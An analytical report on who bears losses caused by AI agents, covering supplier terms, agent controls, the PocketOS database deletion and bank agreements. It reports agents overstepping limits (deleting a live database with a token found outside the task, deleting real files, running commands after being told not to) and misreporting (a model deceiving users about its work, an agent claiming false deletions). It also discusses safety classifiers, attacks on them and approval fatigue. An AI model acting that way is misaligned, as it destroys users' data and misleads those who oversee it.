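Pandit and colleagues chose two services from large technology companies (Gemini and Copilot), two from newer American companies (ChatGPT and Claude) and two from outside the United States (DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat). They collected the 21 documents that made up the terms for EU consumers. Two annotators read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them, such as who was liable for outputs and whether the service could change without notice.

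All six suppliers made only the user liable for outputs, and none explained how users could meet that responsibility. The researchers call this arrangement unworkable because the user can change only one of the things that determine an output, which is their own input. The output also depends on the model and on hidden instructions that the supplier adds.

The annotation also gives some idea of how hard these contracts are to read. In 86 instances the two annotators gave different answers or one of them missed something, and a colleague with experience of legal terms decided the answer. Copilot's terms accounted for 24 of these instances and Le Chat's for two, so the difficulty depends partly on how the terms are drafted. People who are paid to read a contract with a list of questions are also likely to understand it better than someone signing up on a phone.

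This is good evidence about contracts but weak evidence about control over agents. The study covered chat services in general and did not measure whether users could approve, stop or undo an action. It also left out help pages and product screens, where OpenAI explains its controls. A supplier could give users excellent controls and still get the same result if its contract did not mention them.

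Loyal Agents examined whether suppliers accept any of the duties that a human representative would owe. A person who hires a lawyer or a broker is often bound by what the representative does, but can expect loyalty and care in return. The project placed all four consumer products in a category it calls "implicit risk allocation", meaning that their terms shift risks to the user without accepting duties of loyalty. Unlike OpenAI's and xAI's business terms, the consumer terms do not expressly deny that the supplier is the user's agent in the legal sense. Paying for a subscription made no material difference.

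The project's classification is a judgement about wording, and it predates both OpenAI's section on dots and X's new clause. Neither changes the overall finding much. Both use the phrase "on your behalf", which is how one would describe a representative, to make the user responsible.

### The case for these clauses

Suppliers can make a reasonable argument for terms like these. OpenAI opens its section on agents by stating that users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent. Users also know, as suppliers do not, whether a folder holds old receipts or the only copy of a novel, and they can back it up. If suppliers paid for every loss, some users would take less care.

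A subscription costs $20 a month, but a single action by the agent can cost the user far more than a lifetime of fees. Anthropic states that it would not offer its service on these terms without the limits.

The strength of this argument depends on how often large losses happen. If one subscriber in 10,000 lost $30,000 each year, full compensation would cost $3 per subscriber a year, or about 1 percent of a $240 annual subscription. If one in 125 did, compensation would cost as much as the subscription itself. Suppliers are best placed to estimate the real rate.

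Home insurers can rely on averages because houses mostly burn down one at a time. A faulty model update could harm a great many users on the same day, and 10,000 losses of $30,000 would come to $300 million. That risk is a good reason for some kind of cap but a weaker reason for setting it at $120, and it does not explain why a cautious customer cannot pay an extra $3 a year for more protection.

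### What a consumer can check

The homebuyer could have called the company handling the sale and asked for the account number. The call would have taken a few minutes, she was sending $30,000, and sending buyers false payment details is a known fraud. The advice to confirm independently is sound here, and she bears a fair share of the responsibility for ignoring it.

Much of what suppliers offer to do for consumers is hard for the user to check. OpenAI gives the examples of a dot that looks for a cheaper internet plan, watches for suitable apartments and helps rearrange the shifts at a volunteer event. The user would have to repeat the apartment search to check that the dot had not missed a better apartment. OpenAI also advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask", which weakens the argument that the user chose the task.

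OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects ten apps would have to read at least twenty documents, and would learn little from them about how the agent will behave.

A user reviewing an agent's work often has to rely on the agent's own account of it. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news summary of a report in the newsletter Platformer, OpenAI abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI discovered this in testing and used a different model for its dots agent, as a responsible supplier should. But a subscriber could not have run those tests, and cannot tell a false report of a finished task from a true one until something goes wrong.

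Experience with an agent can also be a poor guide to how it will perform. All six suppliers that Pandit and colleagues studied reserve the right to change the service without notice, and the change can include the model. A careful user who has learned over three months which jobs the agent does well may then be trusting a different system because of how the old one performed.

So it seems fair to hold consumers responsible for the access they grant, the instructions they give and the checks they could easily have made, but the terms go much further. If the homebuyer had required the agent to ask her before any payment, and it had paid the fraudster without asking, she would still be responsible under Anthropic's clause on "all Actions" and OpenAI's clause on what agents do on the user's behalf. Neither clause makes an exception for an agent that breaks a limit its user has set. The suppliers'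 argument from choice fails here because she chose correctly and the software did not comply. Suppliers could accept liability, even if capped, when their own limits and stop buttons fail, and still leave users responsible for the tasks they choose.

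## Developer terms: agent frameworks and coding tools

Developers who build agents, or use them to write software, accept different contracts from consumers with a $20 subscription. They also have more control, since they can often read the code that runs the agent, choose its tools and set its permissions. This makes developers' responsibility easier to justify than consumers', but how much easier depends on whether those controls work and whether anyone else in the supply chain has promised to pay for a failure.

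### Free licences and commercial terms

Agent frameworks, the software kits for building agents, are mostly free and come with a short open-source licence. The best known is the MIT licence, which is only 171 words long (*The MIT License, Line by Line*, 2016). It lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The software comes "as is", without warranty of any kind, and its authors accept no liability for damages.

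The Apache 2.0 licence is longer but has much the same effect. It does let a company that builds on the software sell its customers a warranty, provided it acts at its own risk and protects the original authors from any resulting claims.

LangChain publishes its framework under the MIT licence, and OpenAI (2026) does the same with its Agents SDK. Microsoft chose the MIT licence for its Agent Framework in 2025, and the non-profit foundation that now runs OpenClaw has pledged to keep that program under the same licence. Google chose Apache 2.0 for its Agent Development Kit. The blog codenote lists Apache 2.0 as the licence for two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

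Anthropic applies its commercial terms to the Claude Agent SDK, except for components that carry their own licence. The ecosyste.ms directory entry *anthropics/claude-agent-sdk-python* lists the Python version's code under the MIT licence. But Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* prohibits companies that include Claude Code itself in their products from modifying it.

The disclaimers in free licences make sense for volunteers, who earn nothing from the code they publish and do not know who is using it. Few people would publish anything if a stranger's lost database could bankrupt them. EU product liability law also makes allowance for free software that nobody supplies commercially. The MIT licence gives OpenAI the same protection as a volunteer, but the case for that protection is weaker when a company gives away a framework and sells the models that developers use with it. OpenAI's kit does,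 however, also work with more than 100 other models.

Most agents built with a free framework still call a paid model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the business customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate. The terms cap liability at 12 months' fees. Unlike the consumer cap, this one also limits most of what the customer could owe Anthropic. Neither side owes the other for indirect losses, which under the terms include lost profits and lost data.

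Anthropic and the customer also indemnify each other, and the cap does not apply to these indemnities. Anthropic covers claims that the customer's paid use of Claude, or Claude's output, infringes someone's intellectual property, but not claims about an agent's other mistakes. Its indemnity also excludes intellectual property claims that arise from combining Claude with technology Anthropic did not provide, as most agents do.

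Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, rewrote its terms in June 2026 to account for AI agents. Its *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026) describes the purpose as clarifying "shared responsibility". Under Vercel's *Terms of Service*, customers must configure permissions, confirmation steps and other safeguards. They also agree to be "legally bound by the actions taken on your behalf" by Vercel's AI features in accordance with their settings.

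The reference to settings could help a customer whose agent breaks a limit, since the customer agreed to be bound only by actions within that limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer clauses contain no such exception. But Vercel omits the reference for other companies' agents that the customer connects, and it disclaims responsibility for losses caused by its own agents or by theirs. A customer might therefore not be bound by a purchase that Vercel's agent made against its settings, but would still struggle to make Vercel pay for a database that the agent deleted.

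### How the terms of coding tools differ

Christoph Treude's *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* examines 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and classified the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, the supplier's use of data, and whether the wording anticipates automated use. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

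Treude reports that all nine suppliers make users responsible for the correctness and legality of the code. The indemnities vary more. Replit's customers must cover any loss Replit suffers from their use of the platform. Cursor's customers must cover claims that arise from unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of other people's rights, and content they submit. JetBrains' indemnity includes claims about outputs, so a developer may have to defend JetBrains against a lawsuit over code that JetBrains' product wrote.

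OpenAI, in turn, indemnifies business customers against certain claims over outputs, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". It also excludes beta features. Requiring customers to use safety features as a condition of indemnity is reasonable where they had a real choice. A developer who chooses to switch off a filter that flags copied code should not expect OpenAI to pay for the copying. The word "ignored" is less clear, since it might cover a developer who clicked through a warning after seeing a hundred false ones.

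The study is better evidence of the general pattern than of which supplier offers the best terms, because Treude quotes example clauses but does not systematically record which supplier has which clause. For example, he cites Anthropic's consumer terms for their liability cap, although they also contain an indemnity. He quotes only the consumer cap, with its $100 minimum, so he does not show how caps vary for businesses. For Amazon's tool, he uses a single service agreement from 2023.

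More broadly, Treude criticizes these contracts for treating delegating work to an agent as just another way of using software. Under them, a developer who accepts suggestions line by line has the same responsibility as one who leaves an agent running overnight. He suggests recording separately who started an action, who approved the plan, who carried it out and who put the result into use. Such a record would help a court even if the contract stayed the same.

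### One loss passed down the chain

Suppose the company that sells the property firm's repairs agent built it with LangChain and runs it on Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models. While tidying up duplicate entries, the agent deletes the firm's maintenance records, which cost £50,000 to reconstruct. Over the past year the product company has paid £9,000 in model fees across all its customers. The property firm has paid the product company £600, and the product company's terms cap its liability at that amount.

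| Party | Terms that apply | What it has promised to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial terms | Probably nothing, because they exclude lost data, and never more than £9,000 |
| Amazon | Anthropic's terms, because Anthropic is the seller | Nothing for a fault in Claude |
| LangChain | MIT licence | Nothing |
| Product company | Its own standard terms | At most £600 |
| Property firm | Its agreements with tenants | Whatever it owes the tenants |

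AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, which may surprise customers who pay Amazon for it. It lists Amazon as the seller of some other models, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

The property firm recovers £600 at best and bears the remaining £49,400. It has no contract with Anthropic or LangChain, and the product company's contract with Anthropic does not help it. None of the suppliers has promised anything to a tenant whose urgent repair request was lost with the records, so the tenant would have to sue in tort. If the firm had instead set up OpenClaw itself, there would be no product company from which to recover the £600.

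If the product company promised to compensate the firm in full, it would owe £50,000 and could recover at most £9,000 from Anthropic. If a faulty model update deleted the records of 100 similar customers in one week, the company would owe £5 million and could still recover at most £9,000. A small company therefore has to pass the disclaimers on to its customers, buy insurance or risk bankruptcy. Anthropic can do the most about a fault in the model, but the contracts leave it with the smallest share of the loss relative to its resources.

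### The controls in three tools

Developers can do a good deal to prevent such a loss. The following controls are available in Claude Code, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw. "On" means the control works without configuration.

| Control | Claude Code | OpenAI Agents SDK | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | On: displays plans and commands | On: traces runs for the developer | On: shows the conversation |
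| Limit | On: automatic check blocks risky actions. Optional: permission rules and sandbox | Optional: checks on inputs and outputs | Optional: sandbox, tool restrictions and read-only mode |
| Approve | Optional for new Pro, Max and Team sessions | Optional: developer chooses which steps wait | Optional: commands run without asking |
| Stop | On: user can interrupt | Developer must build it into the product | On: user can restart or shut down the program |
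| Undo | On for file edits, but not for every command | Developer must build it into the product | Can rewind a session, but not every outside action |
| Inspect | On: session transcripts | On: traces | On: session transcripts |
| Only the supplier controls | Claude's weights and updates, and the automatic check | Weights and updates of closed models | Weights and updates of closed models |

Customers of a closed model cannot inspect or change its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic can also add hidden instructions. For example, when its servers detect a possible attack in a web page or file, they insert a warning into what Claude reads.

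Some of these controls are strong. A sandbox confines an agent to an isolated part of the computer, even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Developers using the Claude Agent SDK can also block particular tools, according to Anthropic's *Agent SDK*. It is much harder for an agent to delete a database if it has neither a deletion tool nor a general command line.

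The OpenAI kit offers checks, approval steps and tracing, according to OpenAI's documentation, but it gives these controls to the developer. The office manager at the property firm sees an approval request only if the product company built one into the product. The person who suffers the loss may therefore have far fewer controls than the framework offers.

OpenClaw has the widest gap between the protection it offers and its default settings. In its standard Docker sandbox, an agent has no network access and cannot change the system's files. But OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the owner's machine without approval prompts. One command shows how the agent is currently allowed to run, and another checks for unsafe settings. *Tool and agent permissions* explains how to create a read-only agent by editing a configuration file.

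OpenClaw describes running commands without approval as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because the program is designed for one trusted operator. That is a sensible way to decide who may give the agent orders, but it offers no protection when the agent misunderstands a trusted person, as happened when OpenClaw deleted the Meta director's emails. The foundation also says that many people in the movement around the program had never written code. Such users could find it hard to edit the configuration file that would protect them.

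Other companies have added protection. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which intercepts connections to unlisted sites and asks the operator to approve them. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* reports that OpenClaw itself can now rewind sessions and restore saved copies of them. Rewinding a session would not by itself recover an email the agent had permanently deleted from Gmail.

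Documentation shows whether a control exists, but rarely how well it works. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no published testing by outsiders for 23. Without such results, it is hard for a developer to judge which controls to rely on before accepting responsibility for the result.

### How well approval works in practice

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about one control, the approval prompt. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone does not show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they exercise judgement over some decisions.

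To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 943, an increase of little more than half a percentage point.

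These testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer guarding a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, warn of approval fatigue too, but their company, Anthropic's competitor Cursor, also offers an automatic alternative.

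Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, so the people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model, rather than a person, graded the harm.

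Many users also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62 percent of users have bypassed them at some point or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A developer who has done this has a weaker complaint after an accident, but when most users do it, the supplier can predict it and should design for it.

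People may be better at stopping an agent than at approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task, but it does not help with a command that deletes everything in a second.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had chosen a different setting. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. The evidence suggests this makes users safer. Anthropic can also improve the classifier in ways its customers cannot. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with specially designed examples, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks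 fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The change also moves control from the user to Anthropic. In the experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If a command like these destroyed a customer's files, Anthropic's classifier, not the customer, would have approved it. Anthropic's announcement does not mention liability. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is good advice if there are only a few to review. But the case for holding the customer responsible for the classifier's mistakes weakens as the classifier makes more of the decisions.

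### Whether the user is really in charge

Contracts like Vercel's bind customers to an AI agent's actions much as the law binds people to the actions of human representatives they hire. In US agency law, the person who delegates, called the principal, can expect loyalty and care from the representative but bears the consequences of what the representative does within the authority given, including mistakes.

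*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, argues that users of AI agents do not fit the legal role of principal. The law expects a principal to have a right of control, but control of an AI agent is divided among the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer and the user. The user cannot observe or change the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters that shape what the agent does. Agents also do not reliably follow instructions. The paper describes one agent that reset a whole mail server to delete one email, and another that said it had deleted names it could still access.

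A client who can instruct and dismiss a lawyer is a principal, even without controlling the lawyer's mind. Cheong and colleagues distinguish this from using an AI agent, because outsiders can try to persuade a human representative, whereas an AI supplier shapes the agent's reasoning itself. They point to a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. A human broker who did that for a secret commission would breach a duty to the client, but the software has no such duty and its supplier has usually not accepted one.

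Still, users have more control than this argument suggests. Someone using Claude Code can set permissions, and someone using OpenClaw can read its code, choose the model and decide when to update. NVIDIA's version can run an open model on the user's own computer, which also gives the user control of the weights. This user would qualify as a principal if divided control were the only problem.

But having the weights does not let the user predict what the model will do. The agent that reset the mail server would have been just as destructive running on its owner's computer. Much of the difficulty is that nobody in the chain, including the supplier, can make the agent follow instructions reliably. A supplier can test for such failures and reduce them, as Anthropic did with its classifier, while most users can only limit the damage.

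Users may be bound by contracts a program forms even if they are not its principals. Vercel's terms classify the outside tools that customers connect as "electronic agents" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. Under that law, a program can form a contract for the person using it even if nobody reviews the transaction. The law treats the program as a tool, so it does not matter whether the program could be loyal or obedient. A contract can also allocate losses without any agency relationship.

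So the argument from divided control removes one justification for the clauses, though it does not make them invalid. A supplier cannot fairly compare the user to someone who hires a representative when the user takes on liability for the agent's actions but is not owed the loyalty a representative would owe. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain harms and legal presumptions against whichever party holds the evidence. Under such a presumption, if the property firm sued over its deleted records, the product company might have to produce the agent's logs and hidden instructions or have the court presume that its product was at fault.

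## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds, and nobody at the company had asked for it. PocketOS was the kind of technically skilled customer that developer terms are written for.

### How the agent reached the database

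The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and had written safety rules for the project. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

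To do this, the agent looked for a token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume holding the live database with one request to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway instructions.

When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the missing data from payment records, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026) reported in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

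Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This answer is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, which may not match the actual cause. The main rule it quoted also concerned git, a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent had deleted the volume by other means. The main facts do not depend on the confession, because Railway confirmed the command and where the token came from.

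### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Railway replied in a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the order of events but disagree about the token and the backups.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Did Railway offer tokens with less power? | No, every token could do everything | Yes, tokens for a single workspace, project or environment |
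| What happened to the backups? | They were in the deleted volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups offsite |
| Could PocketOS get its data back? | Railway could not say after 30 hours | Railway recovered all of it |

Crane seems to have been wrong that Railway had no narrower tokens. But as Abdelwahab describes them, the workspace and project tokens restrict where a program can act rather than what it can do there. A token for managing the live site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete its database. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. Because the post also advertises Railway's safer products, this admission is more credible than the rest of it.

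Crane was right about the backups a customer could see. He cites a line in Railway's documentation warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and he didn't know about the offsite copies. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that this took 30 minutes. Cooper was counting from when he and Crane connected, two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

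Cursor and Anthropic appear to have said nothing in public that week. ABC News asked both companies for comment but published no reply, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

### Who could have prevented the loss

Three companies and their customer each had some operational control over what happened.

| Control | Who had it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| See | PocketOS, through Cursor | Crane does not say whether anyone was watching |
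| Limit | PocketOS, which stored the token, and Railway, which designed it | The agent could read a token with access to the whole account |
| Approve | PocketOS and Cursor, through Cursor's settings, and Railway, through its API | Nobody approved the deletion, and the API did not ask |
| Stop | PocketOS, in theory | A single request did all the damage |
| Undo | Railway | Deletions from its website had a 48-hour delay, but deletions through the API did not |
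| Inspect | PocketOS and Railway | Both could identify the command afterwards |

The largest gap in Crane's account is that it doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands. If someone at PocketOS had let Cursor run commands without asking, the company had given up its best chance to catch the command that deleted the database. If Cursor ran the command even though its settings required approval, Cursor was much more at fault. A third possibility is that the setting did less than its name suggested. A post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, complains that a default list of permitted commands did not block anything.

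By June, Cursor's documentation, as reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), recommended Auto-review mode for most people. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, this mode immediately runs any command on the user's allowlist, runs others in a sandbox when possible, and sends the rest to a classifier. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway would have prevented the deletion. But the mode would not have protected a developer whose allowlist included the ordinary command for sending web requests, which the agent used.

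Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. It already had a 48-hour delay for deletions on its website, and it extended the delay to the API within days of the incident. The delay protects every customer, including those who have never thought about the risk. It also works better than an ordinary confirmation step, which Crane complained was missing. A commenter on The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, pointed out that an agent trying to delete something would confirm the request itself. Crane did also ask for a kind of confirmation that an agent could not complete, such as a text message. A delay works as long as a person notices the deletion in time, and Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes.

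PocketOS could also have taken simple precautions. It could have kept the token out of files that the agent could read. Crane says he would never have stored it there had he known what it could do, but he cites nothing that indicated its powers were limited. The company could also have kept a recent copy of the database with another provider. That copy would also have helped after a human mistake or a failure at Railway, so the company had reason to keep one even without foreseeing that an agent might misbehave.

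Cursor could check commands more strictly, and Anthropic could train its models to ask before deleting anything. Both remedies would help many customers at once, but neither is fully reliable. Even Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code let some dangerous commands through. The delay and the separate backup would have worked however badly the agent behaved.

### What PocketOS could have claimed

Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but the news coverage does not report a legal claim. How the contracts would have applied therefore has to be inferred from their terms, and the amounts depend on fees that PocketOS has not published.

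Railway looks like the best target for a claim by PocketOS. It has admitted that its API lacked a safeguard its website had, and that customers could easily create a token with too much power. Railway could respond that the request carried a valid token, that the API worked as it always had, and that the documentation warned about the backups. Against Cursor, PocketOS could cite documentation that, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that "can stop" destructive commands, but that is not a promise that they will. Cursor's terms that winter also made users responsible for the code it produced.

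PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, because it seems to have used Claude through Cursor. If it had connected its own Anthropic account, Anthropic's commercial terms would have ruled out most of its claim and capped the rest.

Suppose PocketOS had paid Cursor $1,200 and Railway $3,000 over the past year, and that the outage cost it $40,000 in staff time, refunds and departing customers. If both suppliers capped their liability at a year's fees, as is common, PocketOS could recover at most $4,200 and would bear the other $35,800. It might recover nothing, because much of the loss that remained after Railway restored the data was lost business, which technology contracts often exclude.

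The rental firms were in a worse position. They had a contract with PocketOS but no reported contract with its suppliers covering this database. A US tort claim against those suppliers would have faced the economic loss rule, which generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The obvious company for them to sue was PocketOS, a small business that could recover very little of the money from others.

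### Why so many people blamed the founder

Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and much of the response was hostile. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that the internet had sided against Crane. Commenters on The Daily WTF faulted PocketOS for its backups, its handling of the token and its trust in a tool it did not understand, and several mocked Crane for extracting a confession from software. On Railway's forum, a customer called sungkhum asked what the company would change (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Someone replied that people should be fine if they did not leave their key in a random file "like this guy did".

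The Freedom of the Press Foundation went too far in tracing the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. In both Crane's account and Railway's, nobody gave the agent that access, and it found the token itself. Still, an agent that can reach a token has access in practice, whether or not anyone intended it.

The critics could also use Crane's evidence against him. To show that Cursor's safeguards were unreliable, he lists earlier failures, including one from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. Futurism also mentions the Replit deletion in the summer of 2025. If these cases should have alerted Cursor, they could also have alerted PocketOS, a software company that was relying on written rules to protect its live data.

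But Crane's mistakes explain only part of the loss, though they got most of the attention. One commenter argued that Railway's system had "worked as described", and Elish would expect the operator to be blamed in that situation. An interface can work as described and still be badly designed. Railway changed this one, evidently because it thought the design could be better. Crane is at most a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because he had real choices and made some of them badly. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," but said he would still use AI every day.

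### Two later deletions

In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code to modify only a test copy of a project, but it deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes this to a Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another folder, which led the agent out of the test copy. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* says more cautiously that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted the files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Reddit users again thought the developer deserved it.

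That verdict seems harsher than the one on Crane. A careful person would work on a copy, as the developer did, and the developer had given a clear instruction. A junction is easy to overlook. A sandbox that blocked access to the real folder would have been safer, but the developer may well have believed that the copy already served that purpose.

On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. According to Cross, it deleted the syllabus for his autumn course and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. Baude got them back from Dropbox, a file storage service that had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Like PocketOS, he recovered his work because another company held a copy. He could restore the files from the version history, whereas Crane had to wait for Railway to find his.

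Few users would consider page numbering a high-risk task. Someone who checks an agent's work in proportion to the apparent stakes, as OpenAI's terms require for its dots, might not have checked this at all.

### How common such losses are

These three cases are very weak evidence of how often agents destroy data. The headlines would be the same whether the three deletions occurred in a million agent sessions or a billion. Journalists also hear mostly about spectacular losses and owners who complain in public, and rarely about developers who quietly restore a folder from a backup.

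Incident databases have the same problem. The AI Incident Database draws on press reports, and several of these covered the same PocketOS post, so counting articles would overstate the number of events. Entries can also preserve an early version of the story. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

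Many losses may go unreported. An anonymous commenter on The Daily WTF, who claims to work in technical support for a cloud storage company, calls the number of customers who write in after they or their AI have deleted everything "astonishing", but gives no figure. Hosting companies could provide better evidence. Railway now delays deletions through its API, so it could count how many its customers reverse within 48 hours and, if it can tell agents from other programs, how many of those deletions came from agents.

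## Bank agreements that treat an agent's payments as the customer's

In October 2026 several large US banks tried to keep AI agents out of their customers' accounts. In November some banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for whatever an agent does in their accounts. These banks did not supply the agents, so they have a better reason than Cursor or Anthropic to refuse to pay. But federal law limits how much a bank's customers can lose to unauthorised transfers, and a contract cannot waive those limits.

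### From blocking agents to making customers liable

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September. By mid-October, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab had said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Agents could still read balances through approved connections. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America would keep its limits until it had worked out who is liable for payments an AI authorises. The bank also wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.

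CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* cited an Axios report that major banks were detecting agents inside accounts anyway, often because customers had handed over their usernames and passwords.

The November changes came within about a week of each other. Several of the dates below come from *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree that draws on American coverage.

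| Bank | Date in 2026 | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October (reported) | Blocked outside agents such as Muse |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Said it was limiting agents' access to deposits |
| Bank of America | 27 October | Asked customers not to share passwords with AI assistants |
| PNC | 18 November | Changed its terms to disclaim responsibility for agents that customers let in |
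| Citizens | Week of 16 November | Warned customers by email that they answer for everything an AI assistant does |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | Added a section that treats an agent's actions as authorised by the customer |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Brought in terms under which an agent's requests may count as the customer's own |

In new rules in Section H of its Online User Agreement, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside agents at all. If they use one anyway, the bank will consider "any access and actions taken by the agent as authorized by You". Customers are responsible when an agent misreads an instruction or exceeds its authority, and must monitor it themselves. Citi accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority, even if the agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions.

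Under Section H, if the login details that a customer gave an agent are "further shared, leaked, or otherwise distributed", Citi will also treat whatever anyone does with them as authorised. The section makes an exception for applicable law in its sentence about agents' mistakes, but not in the one about leaks.

Citi defines an agent so broadly that the term includes software that takes "non-autonomous action" on a customer's behalf. Read literally, this could describe a password manager that fills in a login form. Tools that Citi provides through its website or app are exempt.

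Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests sent through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself seems stricter. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes it as deeming an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification".

Wells Fargo already had a similar rule for people. The May edition of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they had appointed to use an account, "including those you did not want or intend". But an appointed person gets a separate username and password, and the customer can restrict that person to viewing the account. An agent that logs in with the customer's password has no such restriction.

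### What counts as unauthorised under Regulation E

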